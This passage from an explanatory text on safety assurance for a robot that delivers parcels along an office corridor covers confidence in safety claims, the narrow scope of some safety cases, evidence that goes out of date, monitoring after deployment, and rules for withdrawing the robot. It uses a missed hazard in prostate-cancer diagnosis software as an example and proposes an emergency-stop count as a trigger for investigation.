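Confidence is also hard to quantify. If a team is 95% sure of each of the five corridor claims, its confidence in all five could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how its doubts are related. If the doubts are independent, it is 77%. The 95% is itself unmeasured. A braking test can produce a statistical limit, but no test can do that for the belief that the hazard list is complete.

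SACE attaches a separate argument to points where confidence matters, such as the hazard list. This gives no overall number, but a reviewer can see where the case is weakest, which is more useful than a precise percentage based on guesses.

A safety case can also be too narrow in scope. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) argues that safety assurance often concentrates on technical criteria and neglects the people and organisations around the system. In the corridor, the blocked-exit claim depends on fire wardens who know how to release the brakes, and the sightline depends on cleaners who keep the corner clear. If new people take over those jobs, the robot can become less safe even though its software hasn't changed.

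Finally, evidence becomes outdated as tyres wear after a braking test and as staff and furniture change after a trial. *ACCESS* (2024) argues that some assurance work has to move from development to operation, with engineers updating the case as the system and its surroundings change. This works only if someone has the time and authority to make the updates.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring after deployment. Online monitoring compares the trained component's behaviour with its requirements while it runs, and switches to a fallback if necessary. For example, the corridor robot could log its distance from the wall on every pass and slow down after a violation. Offline monitoring checks for changes that make the requirements unsuitable, such as a new nursery on the same floor.

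In their medical example, software that helps diagnose prostate cancer turned out after deployment to have a hazard missing from the original analysis. It could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Such a diagnosis would have counted as a success in most performance tests. Because of the discovery, the team re-examined the hazard analysis from the first stage.

For the office robot, incident reports should include near misses, blocked doors and complaints, because injuries are too rare to serve as a warning. Each report should name the claim it affects. If a visitor jumps out of the way at the corner, the team has to check the claim about unseen people even if the robot stopped correctly.

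A rising number of emergency stops can also give early warning. Suppose the robot averaged four scanner stops a day during its trial. If stops occur independently at a constant rate, ten or more in one day would happen by chance about once in 120 working days. If the rate doubled, such a day would come about every three or four working days. Ten stops in a day is therefore a reasonable trigger for an investigation, although a party in the corridor could also cause that many. A separate count should cover days with unusually few stops, which may mean the scanner has a fault or people have started to avoid the corridor.

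SACE covers only activities before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues list monitoring over a system's lifetime among the open questions. The office and the manufacturer therefore have to agree on their own rules for withdrawal. For the constructed robot, they might be:

- After any contact with a person while the robot is moving, it stays out of service until someone independent has examined the recording.
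- If it fails the weekly braking test or someone finds it in front of the fire door, it stays out of service until engineers have fixed the cause and repeated the relevant tests.
- After ten scanner stops in a day, it may run at no more than 0.2 m/s until the team has explained them.
- After an unreviewed change to the policy, it returns to the last approved version or does not run.

The building manager should be able to withdraw the robot without the manufacturer's consent, because the manufacturer loses money while it stands idle. The engineer who corrected the fault and a reviewer who has checked the amended case should both sign before the robot returns to service. Withdrawal also needs a plan, including where to put a 60 kg robot that cannot drive and who will deliver the parcels, or staff will be tempted to switch it back on.
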